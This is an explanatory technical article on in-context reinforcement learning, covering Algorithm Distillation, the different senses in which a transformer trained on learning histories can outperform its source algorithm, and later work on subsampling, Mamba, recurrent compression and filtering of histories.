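# In-context reinforcement learners that outperform the algorithms and data they were trained on

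## In-context reinforcement learning, and what it can be said to outperform

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and receiving rewards. Most of its algorithms store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, which they update after each stretch of experience so that the network acts a little better. An in-context reinforcement learner keeps its weights fixed and gets better at a new task because its input contains a growing record of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Since 2022 several groups have built such systems out of transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Some report that their model learns faster than the algorithm that produced its training data, and others that it ends with a better policy than any in that data. Either claim can be true of a model without the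 other.

### Tasks, returns and regret

A *task* (formally, a Markov decision process) has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule that determines rewards. At each step the agent sees the state, or a partial observation of it, picks an action, receives a number as its reward, and moves to the next state. After a set number of steps the *episode* ends and the agent starts over. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, and the *optimal policy* is the one with the highest expected return.

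The smallest interesting task has only one state. In a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a gambler in front of a row of slot machines, the agent has K actions, called arms, and each arm pays out at random around a mean that the agent doesn't know. It sees the reward of the arm it pulled and nothing about the others. So it has to spend some pulls finding out which arms are good (exploration) and the rest collecting from the best one it has found (exploitation). The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) scores this balance by *regret*, the reward lost over T rounds by not having pulled the best arm from the start:

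$$R(T)=\mu^*\cdot T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean reward of the arm pulled in round $t$. If two arms have mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.3 to the regret, and pulls of the better arm add nothing. An agent that settles on the worse arm therefore accumulates regret for as long as it plays. In tasks with longer episodes, regret is the sum over episodes of the difference between the optimal expected return and the expected return of the policy the agent used.

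The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, is a standard bandit algorithm. It scores each arm by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks the more that arm is pulled, and then pulls the arm with the highest score. UCB therefore favors arms that have given high rewards or have rarely been tried.

### Changing the weights, or reading a record

A transformer used for in-context reinforcement learning takes in a log of observations, actions and rewards, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, write such a policy as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where $\theta$ denotes the weights, $o_t$ the current observation and $C_t$ the *context*, the past interaction that the model receives as input. The weights don't change at test time, so the model can adapt only through $C_t$.

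Run and Ding also require that the context carry evidence about the task and that this evidence improve the model's later decisions. Responding to a prompt isn't enough by itself. For example, a model that finds the goal by chance in its third episode and goes straight to it in the fourth is doing in-context reinforcement learning, whereas one that reads the goal's coordinates in its prompt and goes there is following an instruction.

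The word "training" is ambiguous here because there are two learning processes. The slower one, *outer training*, sets the model's weights across many tasks before the model is given the new task. The data for it often come from an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the *source algorithm*, which the researchers run separately on each of many tasks. A *learning history* is the ordered record of one such run, from the first unskilled episodes to the last competent ones. Other datasets are generated by random actions or a fixed rule, without any learning. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the recorded actions, whether or not it was learning. Some methods also replace the recorded actions with *optimal-action labels*, which are training targets that give the best action in a state and have to come from someone or something with knowledge of the task.

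The usual reference point for all these methods is *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which predates their use of transformers. It trained a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state forward from step to step, on trials, each a series of episodes on one randomly drawn task. The network received the state, its last action, the reward and a flag for the end of an episode. It kept its hidden state between episodes of the same trial but not between trials. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to maximise total reward over the whole trial, which amounts to minimising regret. This objective rewards exploration because, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a quick search early on raises the reward of every later episode. On bandits with 50 arms and only 10 pulls, the network collected an average total reward of 6.8, against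 6.6 for UCB; with 500 pulls it fell behind, at 438.9 against 457.6. RL² interacts with live tasks throughout its outer training, so it has no source algorithm or fixed dataset to outperform. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, instead used its final performance as an approximate upper bound for their own method, which learns from stored data alone.

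### The test environments

In a good test of in-context learning, the agent must not be able to tell which task it faces just by looking. Otherwise it could act well from the first step and would have nothing to learn. Laskin and colleagues also wanted environments with many distinct tasks, and with episodes short enough for several to fit into a transformer's context. That excluded the Atari games common in reinforcement learning, where one episode can run to thousands of steps, and left a small family of search problems.

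In *Dark Room* the agent moves around a square grid, searching for a goal square it cannot see. It knows its own coordinates and can step up, down, left or right, or stay put. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so the agent can only find the goal by reaching it. Each goal position is a separate task. An agent that remembers a success from an earlier episode can walk straight back to the goal and stay there, collecting a reward of 1 per step until the episode ends. Laskin and colleagues also used a hard version, a 17×17 room that gives a single reward of 1 per episode, so the agent has to learn from a record of mostly zero rewards.

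In *Dark Key-to-Door*, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with a one-time reward of 1 for each. On a 9×9 grid, each can be in any of 81 places, which gives 81² = 6,561 tasks, enough to hold most of them back from the outer training. Episodes last 50 steps and begin at a random square.

*Watermaze* is a three-dimensional version of the same search. The agent sees only a 72-by-96-pixel first-person colour image and has 50 steps to find a hidden platform. The arena is walled and has coloured patterns that can serve as landmarks. The platform can be anywhere in a continuous space, so the number of tasks is infinite.

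Papers use these names for environments that differ in detail, and the differences change the returns a great deal. Laskin and colleagues' standard Dark Room is a 9×9 grid with 20-step episodes that start in the centre. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used a 10×10 grid with 100-step episodes, started the agent in a corner at test time, and kept 20 of the 100 possible goals for testing. For a variant of their room with the goal in a corner, they give the optimal return as 83. Counted the same way, a corner goal in the 9×9 room allows at most 13, since the agent needs 8 of its 20 steps to get there. A return of 13 would therefore be optimal in the smaller room but poor in the larger one. Returns should be compared only when one group measured them in the same version of the environment.

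### Five meanings of "outperforms"

When a model trained on the learning histories of a source algorithm is said to outperform that algorithm, the claim may be about speed, meaning that the model reaches a given return on a new task in fewer environment steps. That count normally excludes the steps used in the outer training.

A claim that the model outperforms its source may concern *final performance*, the return a learner settles at after long practice, or it may compare the model with the best policy anywhere in the dataset. These standards often differ. They coincide if the histories run until the source algorithm has finished learning, but not if the histories were cut short or the behaviour policy never learned.

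A much weaker claim is that the model does better than the average behaviour in its data. That average is easy to beat because any complete learning history includes a long stretch of poor performance. The last possible claim is that the model has lower regret than the algorithm that collected the data. Regret depends on both learning speed and final performance, and the length of the run determines how much each counts.

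An invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the best possible return on a task is 10 per episode. In each 1,000-episode learning history, the source algorithm earns 2 in each of the first 500 episodes and 9 in each of the last 500. A model trained on these histories earns 2 in each of its first 20 episodes on a new task of the same kind, and 8 in every episode after that.

| Comparison | Source algorithm or its data | Model | Who is ahead |
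|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes played before the return reaches 8 | 500 | 20 | Model |
| Final performance | 9 | 8 | Source |
| Best policy in the data | 9 | 8 | Data |
| Average return in the data | 5.5 | 8 | Model |
| Regret over 1,000 episodes | 4,500 | 2,120 | Model |

So the model learns 25 times faster, but its return stays permanently lower. The speed result also depends on the chosen threshold, since the model never reaches a return of 9. Its advantage in regret is temporary too. After episode 1,000 the model adds 2 to its regret per episode and the source algorithm adds only 1, so their totals are equal by episode 3,380, and the source algorithm's is lower from then on. If the learning histories were cut off at episode 500, the best policy in the data would earn only 2. A model trained on these shortened histories that still reached 8 would earn four times the return of the best policy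 in its data, but less than the source algorithm would if left to run.

### Why imitation should not win

Several of these models learn by plain imitation. The simplest form is *behavioural cloning*, which shows the network a state and adjusts its weights until its action probabilities match the actions in the data. If the behaviour policy picks the right action 60% of the time, a perfect clone also picks it 60% of the time. The procedure doesn't use reward, so nothing pushes the clone to pick the right action more often.

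Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, put this into a bound. For tasks where no trajectory can return more than 1, the expected shortfall of a cloned policy from the optimum is, up to constants, at most

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|\mathcal{S}|H\iota}{N}$$

N is the number of recorded transitions, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states, H the effective length of the task and $\iota$ a logarithmic factor. $C^*$ measures how far the data stray from what an optimal policy would do. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data, and it equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy itself. More data shrink only the second term, so recording more games by a mediocre player only makes the copy of that player more exact.

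Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed dataset, but it uses the recorded rewards to estimate which actions were good. For a cautious version of it, Kumar and colleagues derive a bound in which every term falls towards zero as N grows, provided $C^*$ is finite. This condition requires *coverage*, meaning that the data must include, at least occasionally, the states and actions a good policy would need. The two methods' guarantees differ because only offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't settle which method performs better on a particular task.

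RL² lagged behind the Gittins index, a classical bandit rule that is optimal under certain assumptions, on problems with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the index. The imitator did better than RL² had by optimising reward directly, but it only matched the index it was trained to imitate.

An imitator can sometimes exceed this cap. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the dataset. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which chooses the model's most probable moves more often than their probabilities warrant. In the 60% example, an agent that always takes the most probable action is right every time. This works when the mistakes in the data vary and the good moves are consistent, but it fails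 when the most common action is wrong. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways for an imitator to surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization.

A model that imitates a learning history, unlike one that imitates a policy, sees the whole record so far and not just the current state. It therefore copies how the source algorithm responds to its own experience, including how fast it improves. A perfect copy would have the same learning curve on a new task. By the end of that curve it would easily beat the average return in the data, but on the other four comparisons we should expect a tie at most. Laskin and colleagues nonetheless found that their imitator learned in fewer steps than its source algorithm, although the source reached a slightly higher final return. Lee and colleagues trained their model on optimal-action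 labels instead of the recorded actions, and reported that it had lower regret than the algorithm that collected the data.

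## Algorithm Distillation: imitating a learning process and learning faster than it

Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind call their method *Algorithm Distillation*. In machine learning, distillation usually means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another, but here the model is trained to reproduce a whole course of learning. The imitator learned faster than its source mostly because of how the researchers recorded the source's runs.

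### From saved runs to a model that learns

Algorithm Distillation treats a learning algorithm as a function that takes an agent's history and current observation and gives a probability for each action. The history contains all the agent's past observations, actions and rewards. This definition covers exploration and weight updates because both follow from the history and some chance. Since the algorithm is a function, a network can be fitted to it from examples.

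To get the examples, Laskin and colleagues draw a task at random, train a fresh agent on it from scratch until it has stopped improving, and save every observation, action and reward in order. They repeat this on many tasks. A causal transformer (one that can look only backwards in a sequence) then reads stretches of these learning histories and assigns a probability to each action that the source algorithm took. Outer training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to minimise

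$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $n$ counts the tasks and $t$ the steps, $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to the previous step, $o_t$ is the current observation and $a_t$ is the action that the source algorithm took. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the transformer gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 1.6 if it gave five possible moves equal probability. Rewards are part of the input but, as in behavioural cloning, not part of the loss. The model also receives no target return, unlike the Decision Transformer, an earlier method that takes a chosen return as input and imitates the actions that led to it.

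Full histories are too long to train on, because a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Laskin and colleagues therefore cut random excerpts from the histories, each long enough to cross from one episode into the next. They also hid 30% of the input tokens at random (50% in the hard Dark Room) to keep the model from overfitting to the training tasks. The networks were small, with four layers and an embedding width of 64.

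At test time the context starts empty, and the model fills it with its own actions and their results. Once the context is full, each new step replaces the oldest one.

### Why the best prediction is a slightly better policy

An excerpt from the middle of a Dark Room history might show the source algorithm reaching the goal in about three out of ten episodes. The next recorded action comes from a policy with one more update, so a model that copied the behaviour in its context would predict slightly too much wandering. It could lower its loss by giving slightly more probability to actions that lead to the goal.

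Laskin and colleagues say the model has to learn a *policy improvement operator*, which takes evidence of one policy and produces the actions of a somewhat better one. On a new task, the model applies this operator to its own behaviour. It plays a slightly better episode, that episode enters the context, and the most likely continuation is then an episode that is slightly better again.

The more improvement fits into one context, the more the loss rewards the model for predicting it. If the source algorithm takes thousands of episodes to learn and the context holds four, the policy barely changes within the context, and a model that copies it without improving on it has almost the same loss. Laskin and colleagues think this is why earlier sequence models, some of them trained on data that did contain learning, never learned in context themselves. The Decision Transformer's Atari experiments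 used contexts of 10 to 17 steps, a small fraction of one episode. Faster improvement in the recorded histories should therefore help both by giving the model a quicker learner to imitate and by making the improvement within a context large enough that predicting it noticeably lowers the loss.

### What the model beat

For the three Dark environments, the source algorithm was A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which many copies of an agent, called *actors*, play in parallel and pool their experience to update a shared policy. Laskin and colleagues used 100 actors to collect 2,000 learning histories. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 histories from a 16-actor distributed version of DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the future reward of each action. They trained each model with 5 random seeds and tested each trained version with 20 more, drawing a task for each test seed, so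 every average covers 100 runs. A test run lasted 1,000 episodes in the Dark environments and 160 in Watermaze.

In all four environments, the model's return rose from episode to episode, and it improved in fewer environment steps than the source algorithm needed when starting from scratch. The paper shows this gain in learning curves but gives no single ratio for it. The model also matched the final return of RL² on the Dark tasks and came within 13% of it on Watermaze, although RL² had trained on live tasks for a billion steps. In Dark Key-to-Door, the outer training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks, so most of the test tasks were new to the model.

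In the hard Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues also used *label smoothing*, which trains the model to leave a little probability on actions other than the recorded one. A moderate amount improved in-context learning. It may have kept the model from settling too early on one route through a large room with almost no rewards, but they did not test why it helped.

### One actor's record of a hundred actors' learning

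The source algorithm's step count includes the steps of all its actors. If 100 actors each play one 50-step episode of Dark Key-to-Door, the shared policy has 5,000 steps of experience to learn from. But Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's record separately. A single record contains only 50 of those steps before the improved policy appears, so learning looks 100 times faster in that record than it was.

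Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, used the same arrangement with another standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), as the source. PPO trained for 100,000 steps on each Dark Room task, spread over 100 parallel streams, so each saved stream is 1,000 steps long, or 50 episodes. A model that reproduced one stream exactly would learn a new room in 50 episodes, even though its way of learning was no better than PPO's. Laskin and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their own gain a byproduct of distilling a many-actor algorithm into a single stream.

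The policy of the actor that the model copies improved partly because 99 other actors were searching too, and any of them might have found the key. On a new task, the model has only its own experience, so it cannot improve in the same way. We still need to explain how it can match a policy that learned from a hundred times as much experience.

A derivation by Ma and colleagues helps here. They show that the best possible imitator of a source algorithm $\phi$, given a context $x$, chooses actions with probabilities

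$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\sum_{M}P_\phi(M\mid x)\,P_\phi(a\mid x,M)$$

where $M$ runs over the possible tasks. The first factor is the probability that $M$ is the current task, judging by the context. The second is the probability that the source algorithm would take action $a$ at this point if $M$ were the task. Ma and colleagues call this posterior sampling, although the action is the one the source algorithm would take on the inferred task, which need not be the best one.

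Suppose first that the context contains everything the source algorithm has learned from. The source doesn't know which task it is on, so its next action depends only on that experience. The second factor is then the same for every $M$, the sum reduces to the source's rule, and the best imitator can only match the source.

The case is different when the context omits part of the source's experience, as one actor's record does. The source's next action then depends on episodes of the same task that are missing from the context. If the key is in the top left corner, another actor has probably found it there, and the shared policy already tends to go there. To predict the action, the model must infer where the key might be from the limited evidence in its context, then act like a source algorithm that has had the missing experience. The imitator therefore learns to get more out of each step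 than its source did.

Bandit experiments are a useful check because UCB has no parallel actors and the record contains every pull it learned from, so a model that imitates UCB should tie with it. The results roughly match this prediction. Ma and colleagues' models matched UCB on ordinary bandits, and Laskin and colleagues' model did nearly as well as UCB on a bandit whose good arms differed from those in training.

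### Keeping every tenth episode

Laskin and colleagues also tested whether the model could learn faster than a source algorithm with a single actor. They trained one-actor A3C on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each. Then they *subsampled* the histories by keeping every tenth episode, which left 200 per task. The model trained on these shortened histories learned new tasks much faster than A3C did.

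Suppose A3C reaches a return of 1.5, out of a possible 2, at episode 1,000 of some task, after 50,000 environment steps. In the shortened history, the same return appears at about episode 100, after 5,000 steps. A model that reproduced the shortened history on a new task would therefore reach 1.5 in a tenth of the steps.

To reproduce the shortened history, though, the model has to predict across gaps. Say its context holds episodes 301, 311, 321 and 331 of the original run, and it must predict the actions in episode 341. A3C also learned from the nine episodes between 331 and 341, which are missing from the context. Suppose A3C opened the door for the first time in episode 331. In episode 332, the next in the full history, A3C is barely more likely to go back to the door, because one success changes its weights only slightly. A good imitator of the full history would therefore predict more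 wandering. By episode 341, A3C may have found the door by chance a few more times and begun to head for it. An imitator of the shortened history has to predict that behaviour with only one success in its context.

The experience behind A3C's updates is gone, so the model can't reach this result by repeating them. But it can use knowledge that A3C lacks at the start of every run, because all 2,048 histories follow the same rules. The key and the door stay in place from one episode to the next, the moves always have the same effects, and an agent that has been rewarded at a square tends to return there later. A learner that has picked this up in outer training can narrow the key's 81 possible positions to one after a single reward. An agent that knew the rules could check the whole grid within a few 50-step episodes. A3C starts each task without them and uses much of its 2,000 episodes to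 adjust its weights towards revisiting places where it has already found something.

The speed therefore comes from what the training tasks have in common, which leaves open how much of a learning algorithm the model contains. The LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* argues that in Dark Room a model needs little more than one rule of thumb: if an earlier episode in the context ended in a reward, go back to where the agent was then, and otherwise move more or less at random. A model with this rule would easily learn faster than A3C, but it would be useless in any task that isn't about returning to a fixed spot. The rule is a guess from the model's behaviour, since nobody had looked for it inside the network, and Dark Key-to-Door would need a longer version with two places to visit in the right order. But as an explanation of the speed, the rule fits what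 subsampling and separate actor records would teach.

A commenter on the same post asked why the model is so poor at imitating unskilled play, given that its training data contain long stretches of it. The commenter guessed that repeating a successful episode may be such an easy pattern to learn that it outweighs the others. The commenter's other guess was that skilled play is more predictable than clumsy play, so sampling at a low temperature might favour it, much as it did for the chess transformers that outplayed their training data. Laskin and colleagues describe sampling from the model's predictions and mention no lowered temperature, which counts somewhat against the second guess. The model's own successes may also make further success more likely. After it has found the door twice in a row, its context looks like an excerpt from late in a learning history, and the most likely continuation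 is skilled play.

The subsampling experiment compares the model with A3C, but not with a second model trained on all 2,000 episodes of the same runs. It therefore shows that an imitator can learn faster than a one-actor source, but not how much of the gain came from dropping episodes. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) made synthetic histories whose pace they could set directly, and they report that this pace affects how well the model learns in context. Run and Ding, in their survey, describe the distribution of histories as the critical design variable for the whole method. They add that clean records of a strong learner on unchanging tasks may never teach a model to notice when a task changes.

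### The source algorithm still finishes slightly ahead

Dropping episodes lets the model reach the source algorithm's final policy sooner, but it doesn't give the model a better policy to imitate, because the last remaining episodes still come from the source. The model ended slightly below the source's final level, though Laskin and colleagues point out that the source had the advantage of a separate network for each task, whereas the model used one set of weights for all of them.

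The claim that Algorithm Distillation outperforms its source algorithm is about learning speed, and a weak source still lowers the imitator's performance. In Ma and colleagues' version of Dark Key-to-Door, PPO performed poorly with the rare rewards, and the models that imitated it earned less than two other in-context methods. Those methods had received extra information: optimal actions in one case and desired returns in the other.

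### Expert data and weak demonstrations

To test whether a long enough context lets any transformer learn in this way, whatever its training data, Laskin and colleagues trained the same architecture, with the same multi-episode contexts, on expert behaviour alone. On new tasks in Dark Room, the hard Dark Room and Watermaze, this model's return stayed flat or fell. It improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode at a random square, sometimes beside the key.

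Laskin and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of exploration in the expert data. An expert walks straight to the goal, so the model never saw an agent search, which it must do first on a new task. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* adds that rewards carry almost no information in such data. Every expert episode ends in success, so the model has no chance to learn to behave differently after a failure. It probably picks a goal position familiar from training and walks there repeatedly. The two explanations could both be right, and they are hard to separate because expert data lack exploration, failure and gradual improvement all at once. The experiment shows that long contexts are not enough without suitable data, but it does not show that the data must come from a real learning algorithm.

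Laskin and colleagues also tested whether the model could continue the learning process from partway through. They filled its context in advance with behaviour from the source algorithm's runs on held-out Dark Room tasks, ranging from nearly random to nearly expert. The expert-only model improved slightly on the behaviour it was given and then stayed at that level. The Algorithm Distillation model kept improving from every starting point until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the demonstration was better.

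This is the paper's best evidence for an improvement operator. A model that had only memorised the average learning curve would start at the bottom of that curve each time, whatever its context contained. The rule of thumb from the LessWrong post would also explain part of the result, since even a poor demonstration may include one visit to the goal, and in Dark Room one visit is enough for the rule to work.

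### How much history the model needs

Laskin and colleagues varied the context length in one of the Dark environments (Dark Room according to the paper's text, Dark Key-to-Door according to the plot's caption). The first signs of in-context learning appeared when the context was about as long as one episode. A context of that length still holds most of the previous episode when a new one starts. The model needed a context of two to four episodes to come close to optimal behaviour. According to *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025), in-context learning will not emerge unless the training excerpts span several episodes.

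The context holds only four episodes, so by episode 50 of a 1,000-episode test run it contains none of the model's early search. The model can still reach the goal because it keeps going there, and each visit puts the location back into the context. A commenter on the LessWrong post described thousands of steps passing through the context until the model works from one or two good episodes.

That is enough when one good episode reveals the whole task. *Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* doubts that it would be enough in large environments with random outcomes, where an agent has to estimate probabilities from many observations while earlier ones keep dropping out of its memory. Laskin and colleagues also name context length as the main limitation of their method, since most environments of interest have long episodes. They found that the method does not depend on the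 transformer. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, also learned in context on Dark Key-to-Door, though consistently less well.

### Robot control with Mamba

Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, applied the method to simulated robots, whose states and actions are continuous. They used Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose computation grows linearly with sequence length, while a transformer's grows quadratically. This let them use contexts as long as an entire subsampled learning history. Because the actions are continuous, they replaced the log-probability loss with the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

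In each of Beaussant and Mounsif's four tasks, the agent has to discover something hidden. In Reacher-Goal, a two-link arm must reach an invisible target. In Pusher-Goal, an arm must push an object from one unknown place to another. Half-Cheetah-Vel rewards a running robot for matching an unstated speed, and Ant-Dir rewards a four-legged robot for running in an unstated direction. They chose the source algorithm and the subsampling rate separately for each task.

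| Task | Steps per episode | Training tasks | Episodes kept | Effect of context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher-Goal | 50 | 70 | 1 in 4 | Shorter contexts learned more efficiently |
| Pusher-Goal | 100 | 35 | 1 in 10 | Short contexts did very well, the full history better still |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | 200 | 15 | 1 in 8 | Only the full history worked |
| Ant-Dir | 200 | 30 | 1 in 10 | All lengths learned, the longest best |

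Beaussant and Mounsif warn against keeping too few or too many episodes when subsampling. If one keeps too few, the histories become sparse and in-context learning becomes unstable. This agrees with the reasoning about gaps, since at some point the remaining episodes no longer contain enough evidence to predict what the source algorithm did next. If one keeps too many, the model needs more compute and may learn more slowly on new tasks. Beaussant and Mounsif offer these limits as practical advice and show no experiment that varies only the subsampling rate. They use rates between 4 and 10, close to the 10 that Laskin and colleagues used. It remains an open question at what rate in-context learning breaks down for a given family of tasks.

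Beaussant and Mounsif also considered what the model would copy when they chose source algorithms. PPO improved steadily but slowly, so its histories were long. SAC (soft actor-critic) and DroQ were more efficient, but their performance sometimes dropped suddenly, and the researchers were concerned that the model might learn to imitate the drops as well as the progress.

Mamba reached a higher average return than a transformer of similar size on all four tasks, over 3 training seeds with 10 unseen tasks each. The margin was small on Reacher-Goal and Half-Cheetah-Vel and larger on the other two. Mamba with Algorithm Distillation also beat MACAW, a method that learns from stored data and then updates its weights on each new task, on all four tasks, though MACAW had far less training data than in its original publication. It beat MQL, which interacts with live tasks during outer training, on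 two of the four. Beaussant and Mounsif plotted the source algorithm's final return as the ceiling. Mamba came close to it on Reacher-Goal and fell further short on the other three tasks.

They read the context results as a sign that harder tasks need longer contexts. The main support is Half-Cheetah-Vel, which also has the fewest training tasks, only 15 target speeds. A model trained on so few tasks may have learned poorly what they share, and so may need more evidence from the new one. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

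### Compressing the history

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues tried to retain distant experience without needing a long context. Their *Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* uses two transformers. The first chooses actions based on the most recent steps in full and a fixed number of *latent tokens*, learned vectors that summarise everything older. When the store of recent steps fills up, the second transformer compresses it and the old summary into a candidate summary, and a learned gate controls how much of the old summary to overwrite. The last few steps stay uncompressed.

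In Dark Room, the store holds 25 steps, the summary has 15 latent tokens, and each compression keeps 5 steps. Every step takes three tokens (observation, action and reward), so the context never exceeds 90 tokens. Their ordinary Algorithm Distillation model used 240 tokens, enough for 80 steps, or four Dark Room episodes.

| Environment | Context, ordinary version (tokens) | Context, recurrent version (tokens) | Computation per action, recurrent relative to ordinary |
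|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 240 | 90 | 0.19 |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 300 | 216 | 0.42 |
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 1,200 | 300 | 0.07 |
| Bandit with a delay | 900 | 165 | 0.16 |

The savings did not reduce performance. The recurrent version earned more reward than the ordinary one in both grid environments and generally matched or outperformed it on the Meta-World tasks.

The bandit with a delay tests memory most directly. An agent pulls arms 50 times, takes random actions that earn nothing during the delay, and then pulls the same arms 50 more times. Ma and colleagues trained all their models on UCB histories with a delay of 50 steps. An ordinary model with a context of 50 steps lost its early pulls during the delay and had to explore again. One with a context of 300 steps handled the training delay but did much worse when the delay grew to 100 or 200 steps. The recurrent version matched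 UCB at both longer delays.

Outer training is harder for the recurrent model. To learn what to store, it has to pass error signals back through a chain of compressions. Ma and colleagues say this makes training unstable, which they identify as the model's main weakness. In the bandit with a 50-step delay, the ordinary long-context model overtook the short-context one after 25,000 to 30,000 updates and settled at a regret of 6.9 over 100 pulls, down from about 33 before training. The recurrent model needed around 60,000 updates to reach the same level, in addition to a separate first phase that trained only the compressor.

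## Filtering the learning histories and planning with a learned model

A model trained by Algorithm Distillation copies its source algorithm's mistakes along with its progress. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, trace many of these mistakes to how gradually such algorithms learn. The algorithms update their weights in small steps, and some, including PPO, deliberately limit how much the policy changes in one update. So even after finding the goal, an agent keeps making moves for a while that its own experience already shows to be poor, and the model trained on its history has to predict those moves too.

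Subsampling shortens the slow parts of the learning histories, but it removes data from good and bad runs equally. Two methods from 2025 keep the learning histories and reduce the model's copying in other ways. One filters the runs that the model imitates, and the other has the trained model choose its actions by planning.

### Scoring whole runs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, collected 100 PPO learning histories on every training task and gave each history two marks:

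$$\text{Improvement}=\frac{\bar R+(R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}})}{2R_{\max}},\qquad \text{Stability}=1-\frac{\bar D}{R_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean return of the episodes in the history, and $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$ are its best and worst returns. $\bar D$ is the average drop in return between consecutive episodes, counting only cases where the return fell. $R_{\max}$ is the highest return available on the task. The total score is $U=\text{Improvement}+\lambda\cdot\text{Stability}$, with $\lambda=1$ in the main experiments.

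Suppose the highest available return is 10. A run that climbs from 0 to 10, with a mean of 6 and an average drop of 1, scores 0.8 for improvement and 0.9 for stability, or 1.7 in total. A run that plays perfectly from the first episode scores 0.5 for improvement and 1 for stability, or 1.5 in total. Ranking the improving run higher suits Algorithm Distillation, which learned little from expert data.

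The improvement mark ignores the order of the episodes, so a run that declined steadily from 10 to 0 would score almost as well as one that climbed from 0 to 10. A run that never finds the goal has no drops, so it presumably gets full marks for stability.

The score then sets the probability of keeping a history:

$$p=\frac{U-U_{\min}}{U_{\max}-U_{\min}}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the histories from the same task. Chen and colleagues' procedure goes through the histories repeatedly, adding each one with probability $p$, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Every pass adds the best history and leaves out the worst. If the scores are evenly spread, one pass adds about 50 of the 100 histories, so the procedure needs about two passes. The best history then appears twice and a middling one about once.

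This amounts to *weighted empirical risk minimisation*, in which some training examples count for more than others. If $\mathcal{L}_{il}$ is the imitation loss on history $l$ of task $i$, the model minimises

$$\sum_i\sum_l w_{il}\,\mathcal{L}_{il}(\theta)$$

where $w_{il}$ is the number of copies of that history in the new dataset. All the actions in a history get the same weight, including the blunders in a good run. (A later method weights single actions instead.) Because Chen and colleagues compare histories only within a task, every task keeps its share of the data. The drawback is that if PPO failed on a task in all 100 runs, the filter still fills that task's quota with the least bad failures.

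### How much filtering gained

Chen and colleagues added the filter to Algorithm Distillation, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (Lee and colleagues' model trained on optimal-action labels), and Son and colleagues' planning method. They tested it on four grid environments and on Meta-World ML1, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks in which the positions of the object and goal change between training and testing. The grid environments were the standard Dark Room and Dark Key-to-Door, a 15×15 room, and a *permuted* room, where the goal is always in the opposite corner but the five actions are shuffled. The percentages below are average gains in mean return over the whole test, relative to the same method without filtering, so a gain can come from faster learning, a better final policy or both.

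| Training data or model | Algorithm Distillation | Planning method | Optimal-action labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid environments, PPO | 8.8% | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Same, with 30% random agents | 27.8% | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| Same, first half of each history | 11.2% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Same, smaller transformer | 12.6% | 13.0% | 4.2% |
| Eight robot-arm tasks, PPO | 11.7% | 46.2% | not tested |
| Four robot-arm tasks, SAC | 44.0% | 9.2% | not tested |

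Filtering lowered the return in only 5 of the 72 individual comparisons, and never by more than 2.8%. But the averages depend heavily on a few large gains. With the ordinary PPO data, Algorithm Distillation gained 25.1% in the standard Dark Room but between 1.8% and 5.0% in the other three grid environments. With random agents in the data, it gained 90.7% in Dark Room but only 1.2% in Dark Key-to-Door. Each result comes from three runs, so the small gains may be noise.

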